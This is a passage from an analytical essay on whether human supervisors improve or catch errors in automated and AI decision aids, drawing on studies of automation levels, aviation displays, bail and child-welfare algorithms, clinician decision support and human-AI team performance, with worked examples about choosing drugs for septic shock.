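Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that more detail would not fix a faulty concept. They re-examined the 18 experiments analysed by Onnasch and colleagues, which had suggested that more automation helps while the machine works and hurts when it fails. Only four of the 18 had used participants other than students, and they compared these with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full simulator.

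In routine work, performance was better with more automation in one of the five experiments, worse in another, and not significantly different in the other three. Four of the experiments measured situation awareness. It did not change significantly in three, and in the nuclear experiment it improved as automation increased, although the usual theory predicts that it will fall.

These results are a good reason not to assume that findings from students apply to professionals, but they are weaker evidence that the level of automation has no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning counted a result as zero when the difference was not statistically significant, and small experiments often miss real differences. Only one of the five experiments gave them figures on how people coped when they had to return to manual work, which is where the theory predicts the most harm.

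Their examples from industry are harder to dismiss. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked levels of automation, then dropped the rankings because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that have no simple order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

Mica Endsley had worked on levels of automation with Kaber. According to his summary, she replied that levels are useful but that designers need a broader model, which also covers the interface and how people interact with the automation. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley fits levels into such a model by having the designer choose one for each function separately and letting it shift over time as needs change.

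Her earlier article, *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), gives the main reason for keeping a way to measure automation. As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over. Nobody could state or test this claim without comparing amounts of automation. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, likewise thought that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

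Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the original ten levels, was less hopeful about formal methods. EE World Online quotes his view that the design of large systems will continue to depend mostly on experience, art, and trial and error. That is discouraging for medicine, because designers can learn from trial and error only if they can recognise the errors.

### Displays that describe and displays that command

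Many critics of treating automation as a single scale would have the computer gather and organise information and leave the choice to the person. Some experiments on adaptive automation support this division because people did better when the computer helped them gather information than when it helped them decide. But those experiments did not show what happens when the computer is wrong.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested this with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. The displays were accurate on some approaches and inaccurate on others.

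| Decision aid | When the aid was right | When the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Status display | Better than no aid | Worse than no aid |
| Command display | Better than no aid | Worse than no aid, with an especially high cost |

Wrong information was also particularly harmful when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

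Perfect reliability is a stricter condition than the argument needs. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the aid is right, *g* the extra benefit of a command over a status display in those cases, and *c* its extra cost when the aid is wrong. The command display is better if

*p·g* > (1 − *p*)·*c*.

In an invented example, a correct status display raises performance by 10 points and a correct command raises it by 12, while a wrong status display lowers it by 5 points and a wrong command lowers it by 20. Then *g* is 2 and *c* is 15, so the command display is better only if the aid is right more than about 88% of the time. The status display is better than no aid if it is right more than a third of the time. If a hospital does not know how reliable its computer is, the status display is the safer choice, because it does only slightly worse than the command display when the computer is good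 and much better when the computer is bad.

The experiment was small and concerned a problem that engineers understand. Pilots can learn the right response to each type of icing, so an accurate description of the ice helps them a great deal in deciding what to do. But a doctor may have a perfect description of a patient in septic shock and still not know which drug to add. A status display would protect her from a bad command but would not help her much to choose a drug.

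### Help without a recommendation

A computer can also give people the evidence for and against each possible outcome instead of recommending a single prediction, as *Show me the evidence* (2026) explains. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this "evaluative AI". *ContextBuddy* (2025) applies the approach to the work of analysts who investigate possible break-ins to computer networks. Its designers were concerned that people may rely too much on a recommendation. But if the system withholds the recommendation until they have thought for themselves, experienced analysts may distrust it and rely on it too little.

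For the third drug, such a display could show how weak the evidence is for both epinephrine and methylene blue, which a bare recommendation to give epinephrine would leave out. The doctor would still have to choose, but she would know that she was making a judgement rather than following an established treatment.

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested another kind of help with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose where to land when they could not reach their destination. One version of the software ranked the nearby airports in an emergency and recommended up to three. A second gave continuous support, which highlighted possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway, even during normal flight, but recommended nothing. A third gave continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency, and a fourth had no AI.

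With continuous support, pilots thought more about matters that the software did not cover, and they accepted this support more readily. They decided faster with both continuous support and recommendations. These results suggest that a recommendation may do less harm if people already understand the situation when they see it. But pilots who think more widely and decide faster do not necessarily choose a better airport.

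Zhang and colleagues also describe similar designs in medicine. One program directs pathologists to parts of an image that might contain a tumour, without revealing how it classified them. Its designers made it highly sensitive, so if a pathologist finds no cancer in those areas, there is probably none elsewhere in the image. Another team studied a sepsis tool that calculated a risk score and sent alerts. They proposed a version that would suggest laboratory tests to reduce uncertainty about how a patient's condition will develop. The results would give the doctor new information when she needs it, though a test that predicts deterioration does not show which drug would prevent it.

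A computer can also respond to the person's own reasoning. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explored tools that build on the reasons a user gives for a decision. If a doctor wrote that she preferred epinephrine because the patient's heart was pumping weakly, such a tool might point out a recent scan that showed otherwise. This could correct a factual mistake, but the tool might also make a poor argument sound more convincing.

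*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the effectiveness of AI support depends on the task, so no one type of help is best for every decision. It recommends judging support by people's performance and recovery from errors, as well as by their confidence and trust. A hospital can do this for a diagnosis that later tests will confirm, but for the third drug it may be able to measure little except whether doctors like the display.

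### Someone still has to decide each case

Defenders of levels can reply that a hospital must still specify, for each patient, whether the pump waits for the doctor's approval or starts the drug without it. Levels 5 and 7 express exactly that difference, but "high automation and high human control" could describe either a pump that waits for approval or one that acts at once but is easy to adjust and stop.

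A regulator also needs a rule it can enforce. An inspector can check the pump's log to see whether a doctor approved each new drug before the patient received it. Checking whether the doctor and the pump were working well together would be much harder. Designers can follow the FAA's advice, crude as it is, that automation should do no more than suggest an option when uncertainty and risk are greater.

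Much of the critics' practical advice also fits the older four-stage model. A status display automates gathering and analysing information but leaves the choice of action at level 1. A display of the evidence for each drug is at level 2 because it lists the options, and a shortlist of three airports is at level 3.

The critics are still right that a level leaves out a great deal. A doctor who approves a dose after examining the patient and one who approves it without looking are both working at level 5. A useful rule would therefore specify both the level and what the doctor must be able to see, change and stop.

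Leaving the choice to a person also requires someone able to make it. In the Tanzanian eye-screening trial, software that only presented the evidence would have left patients waiting for someone qualified to interpret it.

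## Whether people know something the system does not

A doctor might choose the third drug better than the computer does because she makes better use of the facts they both have, or because she has useful facts that the computer lacks. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared people's judgments with formulas that use the same facts, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

### Combining the same facts

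In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies that compared skilled people with simple statistical methods at forecasting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The statistical methods consistently did better, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, but many clinical psychologists refused to believe it.

The dispute was about how to combine information. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts informally, sometimes after talking to colleagues, while in mechanical prediction a fixed rule turns the facts into a forecast. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) surveyed 136 comparisons and found that the mechanical method was almost always as good or better.

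The formula's advantage is often small, however. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes another review, covering psychology, medicine, forensics and finance, in which statistical methods were ahead by only 0.12 standard deviations.

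Inconsistency probably explains part of the gap. Write a patient's outcome as

*Y* = *s* + *v* + *u*,

where *s* is what the recorded facts predict, *v* is what only the doctor's private information predicts, and *u* is what nobody can predict. A good formula forecasts *s*. The doctor forecasts *s* + *v* + *n*, where *n* is noise, because she might judge the same patient differently on another day. If these parts are unrelated and *v*, *u* and *n* average zero, the formula's mean squared error is *V* + *U* and the doctor's is *N* + *U*, where the capitals are the variances of *v*, *u* and *n*. She does better only if

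*V* > *N*.

A doctor who has no information beyond what the formula uses can at best match it, and any inconsistency in her judgment makes her less accurate. If she does have extra information, she will outperform the formula only if that information improves her accuracy more than her inconsistency reduces it.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants had no private information. The 292 participants, about half of them students at a Swiss university, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. They worked from profiles that each listed nine facts about a student, such as favourite subject and family socio-economic status. Participants also received an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers had picked the two sets of estimates to be almost identical. One group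 had to submit the estimate as it was, and the other could adjust it.

The estimates could be checked against each student's actual rank. People who could adjust the estimates did so 63% of the time. Their average error was 18.0 percentile points, slightly higher than the 17.4 for people who could not, even though the adjustments were meant to reduce error.

People were also worse at fixing the estimates that most needed it. When an estimate was wrong by at least 26 points, they changed it 60% of the time, by an average of 9.6 points. When the error was smaller, they changed it 64% of the time, by an average of 11.3 points. This makes sense if the same facts misled both the model and the person. A student who does far better than her profile suggests will look average to anyone who has only the profile. To spot her, a supervisor would need other information, such as what they learned from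 teaching her.

The participants were not experts, and nobody told them during the experiment how accurate they were. An experienced American maths teacher might have done better, though Sele and Chugunova point out that experts might have paid less attention to good estimates.

Several researchers have proposed letting people decide which facts matter and having a formula combine them. On the ward, the doctor would record that the patient's skin was mottled, and the formula would assign it a weight. That should work well for predicting deaths, but not for choosing epinephrine, since nobody knows what weight mottled skin should have in that choice.

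### When experience teaches

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for his research on errors of judgement, and Klein for his studies of firefighters who made good decisions in seconds, but they agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain observable cues that reliably indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. They warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

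Research on learning supports the emphasis on feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) explains that people who find out the correct answer after each case get better at recognising reliable information. Feedback can also help them judge their own accuracy and that of an AI system.

A single job can include tasks that meet the conditions and tasks that do not.

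| Task | Cues | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting norepinephrine | Blood pressure responds fairly predictably | Within minutes |
| Choosing a third drug for septic shock | Few known signs of who will benefit | Survival, days or weeks later, and only with the drug given |
| Deciding on bail | Criminal history and other imperfect signs | Mostly about people the judge released |
| Screening reports of child abuse | Past reports and what the caller says | Mostly about families the agency investigated |

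A doctor may therefore learn from twenty years' experience how fast to raise a dose but not which drug to add, and she may not be able to tell from that experience which of the two she has learned.

Computers also predict poorly when the cues are weak. According to *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, a review of 50 years of research found that even the best-established risk factors for suicide improve on chance only marginally. Belsher and colleagues reviewed 17 statistical models and found that they classified people accurately overall but were almost useless for predicting an individual suicide. Both can be true because suicide is rare. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 20 will die by suicide, and a model flags half of these and 5% of everyone else. It classifies about 95% of the patients correctly, but only 10 of the 509 people it flags,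 or about 2%, will die by suicide.

Missing feedback can also keep people from correcting a false belief. Suppose a judge detains all defendants from other states because she thinks they never return for trial. She will never find out whether any of them would have come back. A system trained on her court's records would have the same gap, although records from more lenient judges might help fill it.

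### When experts supply the right answer

If nobody can observe whether a choice was right, researchers often ask experts instead. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) did this for antidepressants in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. Doctors often choose these drugs by trial and error, and about a third of patients have not recovered after trying up to four.

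The researchers asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose drugs for fictitious patients. Some cases came with a recommendation that the researchers had prepared themselves but presented as the output of a machine-learning program. They deliberately made a third of these recommendations wrong. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best, fair or worst choice, worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The most common rating counted as the right answer.

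| Recommendation | Clinicians' mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Right | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |

Wrong advice clearly lowered the score, while the gain from right advice could have been due to chance. Two thirds of the advice was right, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out, and the average score with advice was 0.356. The score fell most, to 0.262, when wrong advice came with an explanation that listed details from the patient's history.

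The simulated program would have scored 0.667 on its own. The researchers set that score when they decided how many of its recommendations would be wrong, so it isn't evidence that a real program would choose better than psychiatrists.

The clinicians' low scores are also hard to interpret. Some choices were bad on factual grounds. One of the wrong recommendations, for example, was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. This conflicts with published guidelines, so a clinician who accepted it missed something they could have known. Where two drugs were both safe, however, the experiment can't show whether five specialists agreed because they had learned which one works or because they had the same training.

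Most of the sepsis guideline's panellists rarely or never use methylene blue for septic shock. The same majority-vote marking would therefore count recommending it as a mistake, even though nobody knows whether the drug saves lives.

### Compensating for a wrong score

Meehl himself accepted that a person may know something that should override a formula. A man who goes to the cinema every week will probably go this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should predict that he won't.

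The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, provides some of the best evidence that people use such information at work. In August 2016, the county gave the workers a program that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on public records. The score reflects how likely a child is to be removed from home or the family to be reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

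The program turned out to be misreading some entries in families' records as zero, so some of the scores it showed were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation.

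Workers often did what the correct score would have suggested. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. When a report should have triggered the approval rule, they were about as likely to investigate it whether the displayed score was high or low.

The workers did less well when the program overstated the risk. They investigated 66% of the reports that it labelled as requiring an investigation, and still investigated 57% of those it labelled this way by mistake.

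The workers paid some attention to the program. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have triggered the approval rule, and afterwards 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues judged decisions by two standards. The first was the recalculated score, which shows whether workers made up for the fault. This standard assumes that the program's intended output is correct, so it cannot show that workers judged better than a working program. The second was whether the county opened a case after investigating. Among investigations with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case in more than half of those where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This is stronger evidence because an investigator had visited the family, but it still depends on another official's judgement and does not cover families that nobody visited.

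The workers could hear the caller and look up the family's correct records. Much of their advantage therefore came from information the program should have had, and repairing the program would have reduced that advantage. They also may not have realised that any scores were wrong. A family with a long history of problems may have prompted a more alarming call. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found the fault if the program had shown them the data it was using.

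A hospital could expect a similar benefit when its computer has faulty data, if the doctor can get the facts independently. The county's workers had also learned the job before the program existed, and people who learn the job with it might rely on it more.

### Judges and bail

Two results from research on bail seem to conflict. Judges in one county made better decisions than a formula, but most judges in a large city made worse decisions when they overrode a formula.

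*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a hearing soon after an arrest, a judge either releases the person without payment or demands cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court or commit a crime, and the county turns the estimate into a recommendation. The trial covered 1,891 cases and randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

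A decision counted as correct if it released without bail anyone who would not then be arrested again, and required cash bail from everyone else. Nobody observes how people given cash bail would have behaved without it, but the random assignment let the researchers measure how the recommendation changed the error rate and put bounds on how well the formula would have done alone.

Seeing the recommendation made judges agree with it more often, but didn't make their decisions noticeably more accurate. Using the formula alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judges' decisions did. The same was true of Llama 3, a language model given the same facts as the formula. Today's models are far more capable than Llama 3, so this is weak evidence about how they would perform. Even a better model would lack whatever the judge learned at the hearing, unless the court gave it a transcript.

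Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found the opposite in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges could override an algorithm's advice to release or detain a defendant. By law, judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime, so the right decision was to detain those who would and release everyone else.

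Overrides raised the rate of such misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm while releasing the same number of people. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better to choose at random.

The two studies may differ partly because of how often judges release people. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so a judge could beat the algorithm only by making better choices about whom to release. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges who had not seen its advice demanded it in about 25%. Demanding bail less often could by itself give the judges an advantage. Suppose that 25 out of 100 people would be arrested again if released, and that both the formula and the judge pick people for bail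 at random.

| | Demands bail from | Unnecessary bail | Released, then arrested | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 36 people | 27 | 16 | 43 |
| Judge | 24 people | 18 | 19 | 37 |

The hypothetical judge makes fewer errors even though she knows nothing about the individual defendants. The real judges may have known more, because their leniency did not clearly increase wrongful releases, but the trial's estimates were too imprecise to settle whether they did.

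### What the better judges knew

The bail study in the mid-Atlantic city also tests whether judges have useful private information. Angelova and colleagues built a program that predicted the decisions of each group of judges from the recorded facts alone. Its predictions leave out the judges' private information and much of their inconsistency, or noise. If the judges do better than the program that predicts them, their private information outweighs their noise (*V* > *N*). The most skilled judges did better than their program, and the others did worse than theirs.

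In a survey, the skilled judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less skilled judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. Experience may not correct this mistake if judges rarely see what the people they detain would have done. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less skilled judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases.

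A court could not easily pick out the skilled judges in advance, because they had much the same experience, politics and demographic background as the others, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. The court would need records of how their decisions turned out. A hospital could use such records to find doctors who are good at predicting shock, but not those who are good at choosing a third drug.

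Evidence about doctors is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and others (2021), who found that differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. But Finkelstein and others (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. Doctors may know when a guideline does not fit, but they may also trust themselves too much.

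Even an override is an imperfect sign of what someone knows. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Advice to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for releasing someone if the algorithm advised it, so she could follow the advice without changing her mind about the defendant. Looking at the wider literature, Dyevre (2026) concludes in *Man and machine* that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

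### What the outcomes are worth

Both bail studies treat detention or cash bail as correct for someone who would otherwise be arrested again. But bail may not change what that person does. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, distinguish four possibilities:

| | No new arrest with cash bail | New arrest with cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **No new arrest without bail** | Bail is unnecessary | Bail backfires |
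| **New arrest without bail** | Bail prevents the arrest | Bail makes no difference |

Even a judge who predicts perfectly who would be arrested again without bail may therefore demand it from people whom it would not deter.

Imai and colleagues applied this idea to a randomised trial in Utah, which used the same assessment as Dane County. Judges there made their first decision from paper files, without a hearing. They could read an officer's account of the arrest, which the assessment did not use. The assessment still provided useful information. Among people whom judges released without seeing its recommendation, 9.8% of those it would have recommended for unconditional release were arrested again within two years, compared with 17.4% of the others.

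Utah's judges were much harsher than the formula. In 52.7% of all cases decided without its advice, they demanded cash bail when the formula recommended release. With the advice, the figure fell to 46.1%. Whether this was an improvement depends on how harmful bail itself is. The more harm Imai and colleagues assigned to it, the more often decisions made with the formula rated better than those made without it.

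The Dane County results also depend on such a choice. The judges clearly did better than the formula if demanding bail unnecessarily is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. Below that ratio, the evidence favoured neither. For violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35, according to the 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues. More data could narrow the range of ratios for which the result is unclear, but people would still have to decide how much an unnecessary night in jail matters.

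Information that only people had can be made available to a system. Imai and colleagues, for example, used a language model to turn officers' accounts of arrests into numbers that they could include in their analysis. A hospital could likewise give its system nurses' notes or photographs of a patient's skin. This would reduce the information that only the doctor has, but only for things that somebody had written down or photographed.

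A patient's wishes can matter even when nobody knows what a treatment does. A man in septic shock may have told his daughter that he never wanted weeks of intensive care. If she tells the doctor, the doctor can stop adding drugs without knowing whether epinephrine would have saved him. The family or the doctor might misunderstand his wishes, but a computer without that information would not take them into account at all. This is a strong reason for someone to talk to the family, but a weaker reason for a doctor to approve each dose, because the hospital could record the patient's wishes as limits that the computer has to follow.

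## Whether a supervisor can catch the system's errors

A doctor's knowledge that the computer lacks can protect a patient only if she notices that a recommendation is wrong. Research on process plants, aircraft and medicine suggests that people often fail to notice such errors, especially when the machine is usually right.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers often automate a job because they think people are slow and unreliable. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to make the human part of the job harder. She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical production, but each step of her argument has a parallel on a hospital ward.

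Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, including the hardest cases. If a pump makes the routine adjustments to norepinephrine, the doctor takes over when a patient's blood pressure stops responding.

By the time a supervisor has to take over from the system, she has had less practice at the task. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people acquire it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

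The doctor also lacks a feel for what is happening. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. An emergency probably calls for unusual actions, so the person should be more skilled and less busy than normal, but automation will probably make her busier and less skilled.

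Between emergencies, a supervisor's job is to watch a system that rarely goes wrong, which even highly motivated people cannot do attentively for long. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A controller may also compensate for a growing fault, which hides the fault until the controller can no longer keep up. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail in ways that are obvious to the operator.

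### Losing track, checking less and going along

Bainbridge's argument combines several problems that researchers now separate. One is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who work with automation lose track of the situation and cannot take over well. The US National Academies' research review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) traces it to poor monitoring, poor feedback from the system, and lower engagement when the machine does more of the work. A doctor called back to a bedside may not know that the pump has doubled the dose in the past hour, even if she is now concentrating hard.

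Complacency means checking the machine too little. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, it occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention. This is a problem for any hospital that buys a system to free its doctors for other work. However, checking less is not always a mistake. If a pump has been right 2,000 times and another patient is deteriorating, the doctor may do more good by attending to that patient.

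Automation bias can lead people to make two kinds of error when they use a machine's output. A doctor makes an error of omission if she fails to treat a patient because the computer gave no warning, and an error of commission if she follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The same review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

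A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. A graph of recent doses would help a doctor who has lost track, but not one who never looks at it. A doctor who studies both the graph and the patient may still give the computer's recommendation too much weight.

AI agents that ask for permission at every step can produce all three problems. Mitchell and colleagues' 2026 paper on agents describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve repeated requests stop reading them closely. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts. They may assume that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

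### What happens when the machine stops

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested part of this argument by analyzing 18 experiments. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions and calculated the correlation between the degree of automation and performance. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always came with better performance, and −1 means that it always came with worse performance.

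| Experiments | While the automation worked | After it broke down |
|---|---|---|
| All with relevant data | +0.51 | −0.34 |
| Those that compared automated analysis with automated decisions | +0.68 | −0.90 |

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch and colleagues thought that people stay aware of the situation by choosing actions themselves, so they cope much worse with a breakdown if the machine has been choosing for them.

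The figure of −0.90 is uncertain because only two of the six experiments in that row measured how people performed after a breakdown. The correlations show the direction of the effect but not how much worse people did. A breakdown is also easier to notice than bad advice. A doctor whose screen goes blank knows that she has to choose the dose herself, but she may not realise when the system recommends a plausible but wrong dose.

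In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find the same trade-off in their experiment with licensed nuclear crews, who used software that guided them through test procedures. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures or less aware of the situation.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who conducted the 2014 analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a valve in the simulated plant had failed, while the software itself kept working. Working software could easily help a crew deal with a broken valve. The test of situation awareness covered which readings were important, but not their values. The crews also rated themselves as further out of the loop with more automation. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small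 to detect a difference in performance.

The reply is convincing about the broken valve, because the crews never had to notice that their software was wrong. But it does not show that the trade-off affects professionals either, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex workplaces.

### Suggestions and filled-in answers

Supervised systems usually recommend an action and leave a person to approve it. The 2014 analysis suggests that this may not keep the person involved enough, because a recommendation already automates part of the decision. It may also matter how much of the answer the machine fills in.

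Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, compared two kinds of software help for 18 American clinicians, who each spent about eight hours marking medical terms in patients' notes and matching them to a vocabulary of more than 400,000 entries. The matching is hard because a term can have several meanings. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student. For some terms, the clinician marked the words and the software suggested ten labels. For others, the software marked the words and filled in a label, which the clinician could accept with one click, change or discard.

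When the software suggested labels, clinicians were generally good at noticing when they needed to search further. But when they expected the list to include the right label and it didn't, they settled for a poor one. When the software filled in the answers, they still corrected wrong labels, but they were slightly less willing to correct wrongly marked words and took less initiative in marking terms the software had missed.

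The clinicians believed they had been thorough. Those who were better at the task were no less likely to trust the software too much, so a hospital could not solve the problem by choosing its most skilled staff as supervisors. The software never acted without approval, and no patient was at risk, but the experiment shows that people who have the final say can still lose some of the initiative that makes it useful.

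### When an AI gets worse

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, that tested whether physicians notice when an AI is failing. In the trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

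These figures show that human review can both introduce and prevent errors. If the physicians had copied the AI at the start, they would have been right 90% of the time, about 9 percentage points more often than they were. At the end, copying it would have made them wrong every time, but by using their own judgement they got more than half the cases right.

However, only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked. Rejecting some wrong answers is evidently easier than recognising that a system is broken. A hospital that relied on these physicians to tell it when to switch off the AI might have kept using it for a long time.

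The trial tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most systems do in practice. In the last stage, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues. That made the task itself harder, so misplaced trust may explain only part of the fall in accuracy.

### Are people and AI better together?

A supervisor who missed many errors could still improve the overall results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined this by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. The table gives the difference in performance in standard deviations, with positive numbers where the human-AI combination did better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the figures.

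| People with AI, compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people, but people usually worsened the results when the AI was stronger than they were. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while people and AI together did well at creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain.

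*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer synthesis, uses AI agents to find new experiments, extract their results and update the averages. It suggests that the problem persists, since combinations of people and AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The margins of error of the two syntheses overlap, so this isn't clear evidence that combinations have become less effective.

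*Confirmation bias* describes a study by Liu and others (2021) in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks. The study used cases unlike those in the AI's training data, where supporters of human control might expect people to help most.

But comparing the doctor and computer together with the better of the two sets a high standard when nobody knows which is better. Suppose one is right in 80% of cases, the other in 60%, and the two together in 75%. Choosing one at random would give the right answer in 70% of cases on average, so a hospital that could not tell which was better would do better by combining them. In most of these experiments, researchers knew the answers and could identify the better performer. A hospital choosing a third drug for septic shock cannot, so the negative averages are a weaker argument against supervision there, though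 they are no evidence that supervision would help.

### Errors that look like good advice

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four things clinicians need to supervise a system: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. A doctor with all four could still approve a wrong recommendation, because she also needs some sign that appears more often when the system is wrong than when it is right.

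Suppose 5% of a computer's recommendations are wrong. The table uses invented numbers to compare a gross dosing error with a poor choice between two plausible drugs.

| Type of error | Wrong recommendations that look suspicious | Right ones that look suspicious | Chance that a suspicious one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high | 95% | 1% | 83% |
| Worse of two plausible drugs | 25% | 20% | 6% |

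The doctor should usually stop a dose that looks suspicious. But when a choice of drug looks suspicious, the chance that it is wrong rises only from 5% to 6%, so if she overrode every suspicious choice, she would reject about 15 right recommendations for each wrong one. More time and authority would not help her, because wrong drug choices look almost the same as right ones.

The outcome may not reveal the error either. Suppose that the wrong drug raises a sepsis patient's risk of death from 40% to 50%, and that the doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that the computer chose the wrong drug. If the patient dies, the doctor should raise that estimate to only 24%, because many sepsis patients die even with the right drug. If the patient survives, she should lower it to 17%.

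This makes complacency harder to correct. A plant operator who checks too little may eventually face an alarm or an accident that reveals the mistake. If a computer has chosen the worse drug for years, its supervisors may see no such sign, and they may come to trust it because they have never seen it fail. Their approvals can then add to the problem. Levy and colleagues warn that software that learns from answers people accepted too readily can become more confident in its mistakes.

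### Judging before seeing the answer

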